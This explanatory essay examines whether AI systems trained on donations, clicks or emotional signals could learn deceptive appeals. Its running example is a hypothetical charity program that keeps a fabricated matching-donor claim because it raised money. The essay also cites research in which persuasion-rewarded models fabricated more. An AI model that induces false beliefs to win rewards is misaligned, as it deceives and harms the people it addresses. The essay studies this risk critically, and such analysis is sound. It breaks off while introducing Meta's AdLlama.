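# How AI systems could learn which deceptive appeals work from data on human emotional responses

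## What the claim says and what it depends on

Charities, shops and political campaigns routinely send out several versions of a message and keep the one that draws the best response. AI systems can now write the versions as well as compare them, and they can analyze reactions other than sales or donations, such as the wording of a reply or a person's tone of voice. Some researchers worry that such a system could learn which deceptive messages work on people, possibly without anyone having asked for deception. This worry depends on several assumptions, and a reader could accept some of them while doubting others.

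In a hypothetical example, a famine charity has 200,000 email addresses and a program that writes 2,000 versions of an appeal. The program sends each version to 100 people, records who gives and how much, drops the versions that raised little, writes new ones that resemble the best earners, and repeats the process. After several rounds, one of the surviving versions tells readers that a wealthy donor will double every gift made before midnight. No such donor exists, but the program kept the version because it raised money, and it has no record that the claim is false.

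Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by AI, point out that marketers already find their best slogans by A/B testing, which means showing different versions to different people and comparing the results. Clicks, expressions of sentiment and agreement in conversation could be used to train a language model in the same way.

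### What counts as deception

An appeal is a message, or part of one, meant to move someone towards a belief or an action. Persuasion is the use of any communication to change beliefs or actions, and it is honest when it gives reasons the person can inspect. A deceptive appeal works by creating or maintaining a false belief through falsehood, distortion or omission. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, usually covertly, and need not involve a false statement. An emotional response is a change in feeling caused by a message. A system can only infer it from signals such as words, voice, face or behaviour. The outcome signal is the recorded result the system learns from, which for the charity is the donation.

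Researchers use these terms differently. Jones and Bergen treat deception as one kind of manipulation, and both manipulation and rational persuasion as kinds of persuasion. Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most of their theories into three families, which describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each family leaves out some cases. Nagging and guilt trips are hard for their target to miss, so a theory that makes all manipulation covert does not easily account for them, which is why the definition above includes "usually".

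If the charity's appeal frightens people into giving, it may be manipulative even if every statement in it is accurate. The Stanford entry lists heightening a person's fear to change her mind among manipulative tactics, but also says that graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell the viewer nothing new. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. An emotion falls short when it does not suit the situation. Famine is frightening, so fear in proportion to it meets the norm. Applying this test requires knowing something about the famine. A recording of a reader's face or voice may indicate how frightened she is, but not whether the facts warrant her fear.

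The same appeal could also deceive without saying anything false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells her about real recent crashes. A true story about one child can likewise lead donors to believe that their money will go to that child. Whether the appeal is deceptive depends on what the reader ends up believing and whether she gives because of that belief.

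Another version of the appeal has no photograph and no urgency. It states in an even tone that 95 pence of every pound goes on food, when the true figure is 60 (both figures are invented). Readers feel very little and give because they believe the number. This appeal is plainly deceptive, but a system that measured only emotion would detect almost nothing. The donations would still show that it worked. Honest appeals can also stir people, so emotional arousal is a poor marker of deception in both directions.

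### Systems with no aim to mislead

The program that kept the fictitious midnight donor is harder to classify because it may not represent any aim to mislead. Classifying it requires some idea of how such systems work.

A language model is a program trained on text, often hundreds of billions of words, to predict how text continues. It can write an email by predicting one piece of text after another. A reward model is a second program, trained on past outcomes to score how well a new message is likely to do. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make it more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. In the charity's case, the reward model would learn from past donations and score the appeals that the language model writes. Chatbot developers use a version of this procedure with human approval in place of donations. The charity's language model could also learn directly from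 donations, without a reward model.

Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system trained only on outcomes can meet three of these four fairly easily.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when doing so increases the reward it receives in training. More exactly, it has an incentive to influence something about a person if a causal path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In the charity's case, the email changes what a reader believes about the midnight donor, the belief changes whether she gives, and the gift is the reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may still fail to act on an incentive, for example because it has too little data or training.

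Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The donor knows that a charity wants her money, but she probably doesn't know that the sentence about midnight was chosen by comparing 2,000 emails. Whether that makes the appeal covert depends on what she must be unaware of, which Carroll and colleagues leave open. It could be how the system chooses, how it was trained, or that there is a system at all.

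Whether an appeal harms someone depends on how they would have fared without it. A donor who gives £20 after seeing a fictitious offer may have meant to give anyway, or may have needed the money. The donation record looks the same in either case, so training on it does not teach the system to avoid the harmful one. Deciding which changes in a person count as harmful also requires value judgements that data cannot supply.

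An outcome-trained system may lack intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also discuss a stricter definition by Hal Ashton, which requires the system to foresee that its action will cause the result. A program that only keeps what earns money has no model of readers' beliefs. At most it foresees a donation, so on Ashton's definition it cannot intend the false belief. A looser test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The charity's program passes this test, at least from one round to the next, because it would drop the midnight sentence once it stopped raising money.

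Language models complicate the question because a model might claim something even when it has the information that the claim is false. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding models only for shifting a simulated listener's belief multiplied their fabrications. When questioned separately, the models failed to identify some of these fabrications as false.

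The Stanford entry on manipulation discusses whether a system must intend anything in order to manipulate. Its example is almost exactly this case, an algorithm that tries variations of a digital platform and selects those that increase some target behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. The entry lists several possible answers. Manipulation may not require intent, or it may require intent, in which case the algorithm does not manipulate. Technologies may manipulate in a looser sense. Or the manipulation may lie in a lack of concern, either in how the system operates or on the part of a designer who took too little care.

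Philosophers also disagree about whether deception requires intent. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that many of them think it does, and that they use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. One of their cases resembles the charity's program. A man with no opinion about the state of a bridge convinces someone that it is safe when it is not. Thomas Carson counts this as deception because the man deliberately produced a false belief that he did not himself hold. The program also runs without regard to whether its emails are true, but it does not deliberately try to produce a belief, so whether it deceives still depends on whether deception requires intent.

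Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid the dispute by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, without requiring that the system have beliefs or goals. Jones and Bergen warn that a definition without intent can lump random errors together with falsehoods that respond to rewards, which may be more dangerous. Requiring the inducement to be systematic preserves much of this distinction. It would be an accident of experimentation if the charity's program tried the midnight sentence once and discarded it, but if the program keeps the sentence because of what it earned, the false belief has become part of how the system succeeds.

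This behavioural sense is the useful one for asking what a system can learn. The donor holds the same false belief regardless of what the program represents. Intent matters more for blame, and perhaps for predicting what the system would do if circumstances changed.

The European Union's AI Act partly takes the same approach. Article 5(1)(a), as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits certain techniques used with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the prohibition on manipulative techniques as applying even where nobody intended to manipulate. However, the article still refers to purpose in the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".

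### The argument in five premises

With the terms fixed, the claim can be set out as an argument.

1. Systems record people's reactions to messages, and the records are informative about what moved them.
2. Learning from those records finds appeals that work.
3. Some of the appeals that work are deceptive.
4. People differ in what moves them, and a system can detect the differences and use them.
5. What a system learns in this way holds for real people outside the laboratory.

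The conclusion is that an AI system could learn which deceptive appeals work on people. It does not imply that any particular charity, company or chatbot has done this.

Premise 3 can hold even if deceptive emails don't raise more than honest ones on average. The charity's program ranks emails by money raised, so it keeps a deceptive email that is among the best earners, even if most of the other top emails are honest. The program doesn't need to have learned that deception works, or to have any category for deception. Evidence that deceptive appeals reliably do worse, perhaps because people see through them and stop giving, would defeat the premise. But if donors take a year to find out and the program counts donations for only a week, their reaction won't affect the outcome signal.

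The basic claim does not depend on premise 4, because a system that treated everyone alike could still learn a single false appeal that works on many people. Individual differences make the claim more troubling, since they would let the system find a different falsehood for each person. However, Jones and Bergen note that some studies find only a limited advantage in tailoring political and commercial messages to their recipients.

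A sceptic might object most strongly to premise 5. Much of the research trains or tests systems on language models that play the audience, and success with them might not carry over to real people. Jones and Bergen also suggest that AI systems may add little to what skilled advertisers and political campaigners already achieve, or that messages on opposite sides of an issue may cancel out. In either case, a system could learn which deceptive appeals work and still have little effect.

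### Two routes to harm

The charity's director might want deception, and could instruct the program to invent matching donors and find out which invention brings in the most money. Jones and Bergen call this misuse. Or she might want only donations, and get the fictitious donor as a by-product. Jones and Bergen class unintended harm like this as misalignment, and Carroll and colleagues concentrate on this kind.

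The argument differs for the two directors. One who wants deception can supply the false claims herself and needs the system only to rank them. If the director wants results, the argument requires the system to produce false claims without being asked. Carroll and colleagues describe how this might happen. Language models imitate the manipulative passages in their training text, and training on human feedback can then favour whatever gets good feedback. As partial evidence, they point to social media, where companies have had to deliberately push angry posts and clickbait down the rankings. This is what one would expect if systems trained on engagement had been promoting such posts without anyone at the companies wanting them to. They grant that the dynamics of networks and of supply and demand probably explain part of it.

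A director can also move from one position towards the other. Suppose she wanted only results, then reads the surviving emails, notices the midnight donor and leaves the program running. She never asked for a lie, but the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that aiming to get someone to do what one wants, while being reckless about the means, is enough for manipulation. By that standard, the director's conduct now counts as manipulation. It may be more common that nobody reads the emails at all, and a ban on requesting deception would not cover a charity where that happens. Someone would have to check the surviving appeals against the facts, and with 2,000 new versions in every round, checking them could easily cost more than writing them.

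## What data on emotional responses can and cannot show

The charity's program learns from donations, which are easy to record. But the first premise also covers feelings, which a system has to infer from how the reader describes them, her face or voice, her heart rate, the words of her reply, or what she does next.

Research on this kind of inference is called affective computing. Rosalind Picard introduced the modern idea in a 1995 paper with that title and published a book on it two years later. To build a system that recognises emotion, researchers usually record people with a camera, microphone or other sensor, ask people to label a set of examples, and train a program to label new examples as people would. The program's accuracy therefore measures how well it agrees with the labels. If strangers supplied the labels, the program has learned to predict what strangers think a person feels,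 which may differ from what the person actually feels.

### Self-report and bodily measures

Self-report is the most direct measure of emotion, because the person who has the feeling also labels it. But people can have an emotion without being aware of it, and some cannot put their feelings into words, as Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) note in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on emotion and the face.

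Sensors on the body record heart rate, blood pressure or how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweat. These measurements are harder to fake than answers to questions, but according to Barrett and colleagues, changes in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and sweating, do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. A reader whose pulse rises at the famine appeal may be frightened or angry, or she may have just climbed the stairs.

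Barrett and colleagues also describe a circularity in the research. A rise in blood pressure could serve as a marker of anger only if it occurred consistently in anger and not in other states. To test this, researchers need another way to know when people are angry, and they usually rely on self-report or on their own judgement of what a situation should make people feel. Each test of an emotion signal therefore compares it with somebody's judgement, which is why Barrett and colleagues consider "agreement between judges" a better description of the result than "accuracy".

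### The dispute over faces

A camera records facial muscle movements. Much commercial software then assumes that a smile means happiness, a scowl anger and a frown sadness. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* reports that organisations were using or testing such software for surveillance, hiring, clinical diagnosis and market research, among other purposes.

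Barrett and colleagues asked whether facial expressions are reliable and specific signs of emotion. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people who aren't angry seldom do. They cite a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the predicted expression in about 19% of emotional episodes on average. The intensity of the expression had a correlation of 0.32 with measures of the emotion, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Specificity is largely unknown because most studies did not report how often people made the expression without the emotion.

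Company and setting explain some of the mismatch between people's feelings and their facial expressions. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled with the raised cheeks and wrinkled eyes that psychologists associate with real happiness. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted that smile better than how happy the fighter reported being. *Context Reconsidered* uses a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams, taken after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open, to show that a triumphant face can seem to express a different emotion when viewers can't see the setting. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found moderately reliable and specific facial expressions for only three of 13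 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise).

Other psychologists reject this reading. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled the studies again and measured how often an emotion and its predicted expression occurred together. The average effect was 0.13 for full expressions, or 0.23 if partial expressions counted. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably produce their predicted faces. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. It describes the association as up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and argues that it would have been larger still if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not left out some studies,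 such as those of amusement.

Both sides could be right, because they judge the result by different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for social psychology, but it means that differences in expression account for only about 9% of the variation in reported feeling (0.30 squared), which is far too little to infer what any one person feels.

Another objection is that the critics look at too few emotions. Keltner, Tracy and colleagues (2019), in *What Basic Emotion Theory Really Says*, raise it against two other sceptics, Crivelli and Fridlund, whom they accuse of focusing narrowly on faces for six emotions. A much larger experiment has since covered more emotions. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents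 and practical jokes. Viewers chose from 34 emotions to describe what they felt, and human raters and a neural network annotated their faces. The researchers then tried to predict from the faces the average experience viewers reported for each video.

A single viewer's face predicted it weakly, with a correlation of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Averaged faces did far better, at 0.70 and 0.80, after a statistical correction that estimates what large samples would give. The reason is that people differ greatly in how they react. One American recording captured only 14.5% of the relevant variation in average expression, but individual quirks cancel out as recordings accumulate. If one recording captures a share *s*, then *N* recordings capture

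*N s* / (*N s* + 1 − *s*).

If 100 people receive each version of the charity's email (*N* = 100) and *s* = 0.145, the share is 94%. With the Japanese figure of 3.1%, it is 76%.

This calculation overstates how easily the charity could tell its appeals apart. The videos ranged from funerals to pets, whereas 2,000 versions of a famine appeal resemble one another, so differences in the responses would be smaller and harder to detect. Cowen and colleagues also told participants to use their faces expressively, after some in a pilot reported suppressing their reactions. Several of the researchers worked at Hume AI, a company with a commercial interest in measuring emotion. Still, the result is a good reason to separate two tasks that the dispute tends to conflate, because faces may be decent evidence about the video even if they are poor evidence about the person watching it.

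The disagreement over how many emotions exist matters less here, because a system that ranks emails could use any set of categories that predicts donations, whether or not it matches the structure of human emotion. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression highly similar in meaning across cultures, although what an expression means to an onlooker is separate from what the person with that expression feels. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* reports the criticism that a statistical method in Cowen and Keltner's earlier work favours categories the researchers specified in advance.

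### Voice and wording

A microphone captures pitch, loudness and speed as well as words. Listeners usually supply the emotion label, and the speakers may be actors. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) describes sharp differences between the standard collections. Some contain acted dialogue or reactions to scripted scenarios, while others contain podcasts, online monologues or television conversation.

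El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether models trained on listeners' labels can predict speakers' own reports. They trained the models on podcast speech and scored them on valence, which runs from negative to positive, and activation, which runs from calm to excited. Their measure of agreement is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. On a set of unscripted monologues, the voice model's activation scores matched observers' ratings at 0.48 and speakers' own ratings at 0.03. For valence, most models' scores matched the speakers' reports at between 0.26 and 0.34. Further training on acted conversations cut the voice model's agreement with speakers on valence from 0.26 to 0.04.

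The label also depends on when speakers rate themselves. In the monologues, where speakers rated themselves right after talking, observers and speakers showed no agreement about activation. In the acted conversations, their agreement was 0.56. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is because the actors rated themselves after watching their recordings. Watching the recordings gave the actors much the same evidence as the observers had.

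The models did much better when the speaker was talking about something that mattered to her. For the most personally significant passages, agreement on valence reached 0.8 in the monologues and 0.7 in the acted speech, against roughly zero for the least significant monologue passages. But the language model that made the best predictions also judged which passages were significant, so it may have chosen the ones that were easiest for it to read. If the finding holds up, the emotions of a donor who writes back about her own years of hunger would be much easier to read than those of one who sends a polite thank-you.

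Written text has the same gap between writer and reader. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 social media users label 729 of their own posts with 27 emotions or "neutral", then asked other people and five language models to label the same posts. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that were right with the share of the writer's labels that the annotator found. Strangers of a different background scored 0.28, strangers who matched the writer in age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and the language models scored 0.40. The models beat the humans but missed half of the emotions that the writers had chosen. The writers' own labels may also differ from what they felt, because the instructions asked which emotions the post expressed, and people write cheerful posts on bad days. *Fluent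 but Unfeeling* (2025) compared language models with people's self-disclosed emotions. Without examples to learn from, no model scored above 0.4 on either of the paper's accuracy measures.

These studies of text used older models, and newer ones score better on some tests. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models which process both images and text can score below or above the level of agreement among experts on facial emotion, depending on how researchers extract the answer. The benchmark has 2,500 computer-generated portraits, each rated by four psychology experts on 40 emotions. The portraits show no real person's feelings, so even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with the experts.

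A system may also predict a reaction from the message alone. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested whether models could tell which emotion a photograph evokes in viewers. On one set of 692 photographs, the best model was right about 71% of the time, but always guessing happiness would have been right 54% of the time. The models recognised most of the frightening pictures, but none recognised more than about one in five of the pictures that evoked anger.

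### A worked example of base rates

Even an accurate distress detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people use a service, 5% of them are distressed, and the detector correctly classifies 80% of the distressed and 80% of everyone else. It would flag 400 people who are distressed and 1,900 who are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
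|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distressed | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not distressed | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,300 | 7,700 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,300 people flagged, 400 (about 17%) are distressed, and the other 83% are false alarms. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 19 times as many people who aren't distressed as people who are, so a fifth of the larger group is more people than four fifths of the smaller one. The missing data on specificity therefore matter a lot for faces, because nobody can work out how often a flag is correct without the false-alarm rate.

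A clinician could not diagnose anyone from a flag this unreliable, but a flagged person is about 13 times as likely to be distressed as an unflagged one (17.4% against 1.3%). Someone who emailed the 2,300 flagged people would reach 400 who are distressed, whereas 2,300 people picked at random would include about 115. Each false alarm would mean only one wasted email. The same detector could be used to offer distressed people help or to target them with predatory offers.

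The detector can also compare messages. Suppose that one email distresses 5% of its readers and another distresses 10%. If *p* is the distressed share, the detector flags 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) of readers, or 0.2 + 0.6*p*. That is 23% for the first email and 26% for the second. Both figures badly overstate the distress, but they are in the right order, and with 10,000 readers per email, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. With 100 readers per email, the detector would flag about 23 readers of the first and 26 of the second, a gap that chance could easily produce or reverse. The comparison also assumes that false alarms are equally common for both emails. If one email leads contented readers to reply in sad words, the ranking could be wrong however many people receive it.

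### The Facebook experiment

Behaviour is the easiest signal to collect. A website can log clicks, the time between scrolls, and whether and how people reply, and the log needs no human labels if the aim is only to record what people did. But behaviour is weak evidence of feeling. People click out of curiosity, out of anger or by accident, and a long pause may mean that a reader is absorbed or has left the room.

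The best-known attempt to detect emotion in behaviour at scale measured it from the words people wrote. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, altered the News Feed, Facebook's main page of friends' posts, for 689,003 people during one week in January 2012. Software hid some posts containing at least one positive word from one group of users, and some containing at least one negative word from another. Each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden from a given viewing, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts, which contained about 122 million words in total.

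When people saw fewer positive posts, their share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and their share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, their share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and their share of positive words rose by 0.06. These effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, so even the largest was only a fiftieth of the typical spread between people. No one could detect such a change in an individual. Kramer and colleagues argued that even the smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

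Counting words is also an imperfect way to measure emotion. The program counts the "happy" in "not happy" as a positive word. A more serious problem is that a user may match the tone of the posts around her without any change in mood. Kramer and colleagues argue that imitation does not fully explain the results, because hiding negative posts also increased positive words. But the effects of hiding one kind of post on the opposite kind of word were the smallest in the experiment. They also note that word counts correlate with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being. This correlation supports using the counts as a rough index, but it does not show that a shift of one word in a thousand reflects a shift in feeling.

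The journal, *PNAS*, responded formally to the complaint about consent. The users had agreed to Facebook's general data policy, which the paper treated as informed consent, and Cornell University's ethics board had decided that the work fell outside its programme because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on human subjects, but that its data collection may not have fully met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, raised a different ethical concern, that manipulating content on such a scale has unknown consequences for the people involved. They studied contagion on Twitter by observing what users saw and wrote, without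 altering it.

The Facebook experiment also found that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. A company that wanted its users to write more could have acted on the total word count without considering how anyone felt.

### Learning without a label for emotion

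The charity's program also has no category for fear, guilt or hope, but it can still find that one version of the appeal raises more money than another, much as advertising systems learn from clicks. So whoever is right about faces, the first premise requires a record that links each message to an outcome, and enough readers to distinguish real differences from noise. Such a record can show which message moved people, but not which sentence did so or through what feeling.

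Emotion data could help the program learn faster. If one reader in a hundred gives (another invented figure), sending a version to 100 people yields about one gift, and the program would need many more readers to distinguish a good version from a lucky one. Reading each person's reply or facial reaction would produce far more data from the same 100 people, without the wait for donations. This helps only if the readings predict donations reasonably well; if they don't, the program would just make the wrong choices sooner.

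Emotion data could also help the program guess why an appeal worked. If many replies to the midnight version expressed worry about missing the deadline, the program could infer that urgency was the reason and write its next batch accordingly, instead of varying sentences at random. The guess might be wrong, since observers and models are poor at identifying what people feel, but the program could test it against donations to the next batch. If the charity trained the program on detected worry alone, the program would lose that check and keep the emails that best triggered the detector.

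## How a system learns which appeals succeed

A charity with a record of who gave can use it to compare two emails, to adjust how it divides its mailing list among many emails as results come in, to predict how an unsent email would do, or to train a language model to write emails that score well. The second premise, that learning from recorded reactions finds appeals that work, depends on these methods, all of which need a lot of data.

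### Comparing two messages

In an A/B test, the charity randomly assigns each person to one of two emails and compares the share of each group that gives. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in wealth, generosity and everything else, so if the difference in giving is larger than chance would explain, the emails must have caused it.

Suppose that 5% of readers would give in response to one email and 6% in response to the other. Statisticians usually set two standards for detecting such a gap. With a significance level of 5%, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in 20 if the emails were equally good. With a power of 80%, it would detect a real one-point gap four times out of five. The number of people the charity needs for each email is then approximately

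*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For 5% and 6%, that is about 8,150 people per email. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a difference of half a point (5% against 5.5%) takes nearly four times as many, about 31,200.

By this standard, the charity's 200,000 addresses are enough to test 24 emails, but the charity is trying to test 2,000. Even if every version had the same true rate of one gift per 100 readers, about seven of the 2,000 would bring in five or more gifts from their 100 readers by chance, and the program would rank them among its best. Sending those versions to new readers would reveal most of the errors, because a version is unlikely to get that many gifts by chance twice.

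A company that cares more about profit than certainty can accept weaker evidence. The effects of online ads are often so small that the usual sample-size formula may require more people than there are consumers, according to Drexel LeBow's *A New Approach to A/B Testing Can Pay Off*, which describes research by Feit and Berman. In such cases, the article recommends running whichever ad did best in a smaller test.

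In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) analysed 17,681 headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy did not calculate in advance how many readers each test needed, and it typically showed each version about 3,100 times. By the formula above, this is enough to reliably distinguish a click rate of 1.5% from one of about 2.5%, but not from one of 2%. In one test, a headline that called Yoko Ono the only thing standing between New York and catastrophic fracking drew 34 clicks from 2,734 views. A plainer headline about the state's water supply drew 15 from 2,675, and one about how readers could help drew 19 from 2,639. The Yoko Ono headline clearly beat the one about water, but its lead over the one about helping falls just short of the 5% standard. Its sweeping claim or Ono's name may have attracted readers, but the test recorded only clicks, so it cannot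 show which.

### Shifting traffic during the test

An A/B test keeps sending the weaker email to half of the group until the test ends. A bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", reduces this waste by sending more people the email that is doing better while still trying the others. One common rule, the upper confidence bound, gives each version a score of

average success so far + α√(ln *t* / *n*),

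where *t* is the total number of emails sent, *n* is the number sent of this version, and α sets how much the algorithm explores. The next reader gets the version with the highest score. The second term is large for a version that few people have seen, so the algorithm keeps trying a neglected version until there is enough data to rule it out.

In an invented example with α at 0.1, version A has gone to 1,000 people and 6% gave, while version B has gone to 100 people and 5% gave. A scores 0.068 and B scores 0.076, so the next reader gets B. If B's success rate is still 5% once it has gone to 400 people in total, its score drops to 0.063 while A's is 0.069, and the algorithm returns to A. Gifts can take days to arrive, so a charity would have to send its emails in batches and update the scores between them.

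Bandits do worse when readers are scarce, because they start by treating all versions as equally promising and can settle on a weak one by chance. To address this, Ye and colleagues trained a language model on past Upworthy tests to predict each headline's click rate, then entered the predictions into the bandit as if they were results from earlier readers. Their model identified the winning headline in 46.9% of tests, against 33% for random guessing. People asked to pick the catchier of two headlines did no better than chance. In simulations on Upworthy's data, combining the model with a bandit produced 6–7% more clicks than the bandit alone when there were few readers, and 2–3% more when there were many. The models date from 2024 and the clicks from a decade earlier, so the accuracy figures may not hold for current models or readers. But the simulations suggest that a mediocre prediction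 is enough to keep many readers from seeing the weakest headlines.

A bandit algorithm also removes the pause at the end of an A/B test, when somebody might read the winning email before most of the list receives it. If the email with the fictitious midnight donor is winning, the algorithm sends it to more and more people while the test is still running.

### Predicting how a new message will do

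A reward model can score messages that no one has seen yet, which A/B tests and simple bandits cannot do. Developers often train the model to predict which of two messages for the same product did better, rather than to predict click rates directly, because click rates depend on much besides the wording. Ads for restaurants and ads for houses, for example, attract different numbers of clicks however they are worded.

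The Bradley-Terry formula turns the model's scores into a probability. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two messages, then

P(A beats B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Two appeals with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring appeal a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the prediction. During training, the penalty for each pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the actual winner. The penalty is 0.11 if P was 90% and 2.3 if P was 10%, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Over many pairs, the model learns to give high scores to wording that recurs among winners.

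The quality of the pairs limits what the model can learn. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a language model directly on pairs of product titles from Alibaba's shopping platforms, without a separate reward model. When trained on products with at most 100 page views, the model ranked the better title higher in 52.3% of test pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. When trained on products with more than 500 views, it did so in 57.6%. Titles from a model trained on 50,000 pairs of mixed quality beat titles written by people in only 42.1% of comparisons.

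Chen and colleagues then gave more weight to pairs in which the winner had a large lead and had also won in a duplicate test with identical settings. They also changed the system to produce candidate titles by imitating varied examples of successful ones. The new system's titles had a click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) 1.11% higher, in relative terms, than human-written titles. Better use of noisy results probably contributed to this gain, but the figure reflects the effect of both changes.

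### Training a model to write for the reward

A system can use a reward model to rank the texts that a language model writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a search ad system at Baidu, the Chinese search company. For each search query, the language model writes five ads and the system scores them. The system then subtracts the average of the five scores from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Training makes the above-average ads slightly more likely and the below-average ones slightly less likely, and the cycle repeats with new queries.

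A common version of the training objective is to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)].

Here *x* is the request, such as an ad to rewrite, and *y* is the text that the model writes in response. The first term, *r*(*x*, *y*), is the reward model's score for that text. In the second term, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model now writes *y*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the original model would have. If these are equal, their ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. If the new model is ten times as likely to write the text, the logarithm is 2.3. The average of this logarithm over the texts the new model writes is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the model could learn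 to produce odd strings of words instead of normal English because they happened to score well.

The penalty discourages any change from the original model, so it does little to discourage a false claim that the original model already made occasionally. The model that best meets the objective above multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(*r*/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model makes up a midnight donor in one of every 1,000 appeals, and that the reward model scores those appeals 0.5 higher than the rest, which all score the same. The share of appeals with the fictitious donor would rise to about 0.3% with β at 0.5, and to 13% with β at 0.1.

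*Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, a survey by Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023), reports that advertising researchers have used predicted clicks as a reward since at least 2019. It describes a 2021 system whose developers added a second reward to stop the model from writing attractive phrases, such as "free shipping" and "official site", that the advertiser's page did not support. Without that reward, the share of ads with unsupported claims was significantly higher. Predicted clicks alone evidently did not keep the ads faithful to the page, although an unsupported claim can still be true, as when a shop offers free shipping but does not mention it there.

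### AdLlama

The most detailed public account of the whole process is Meta's paper *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes AdLlama, a model that rewrites ads. An advertiser types an ad, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can accept, edit or ignore them. Each ad can run with up to five versions of its text.

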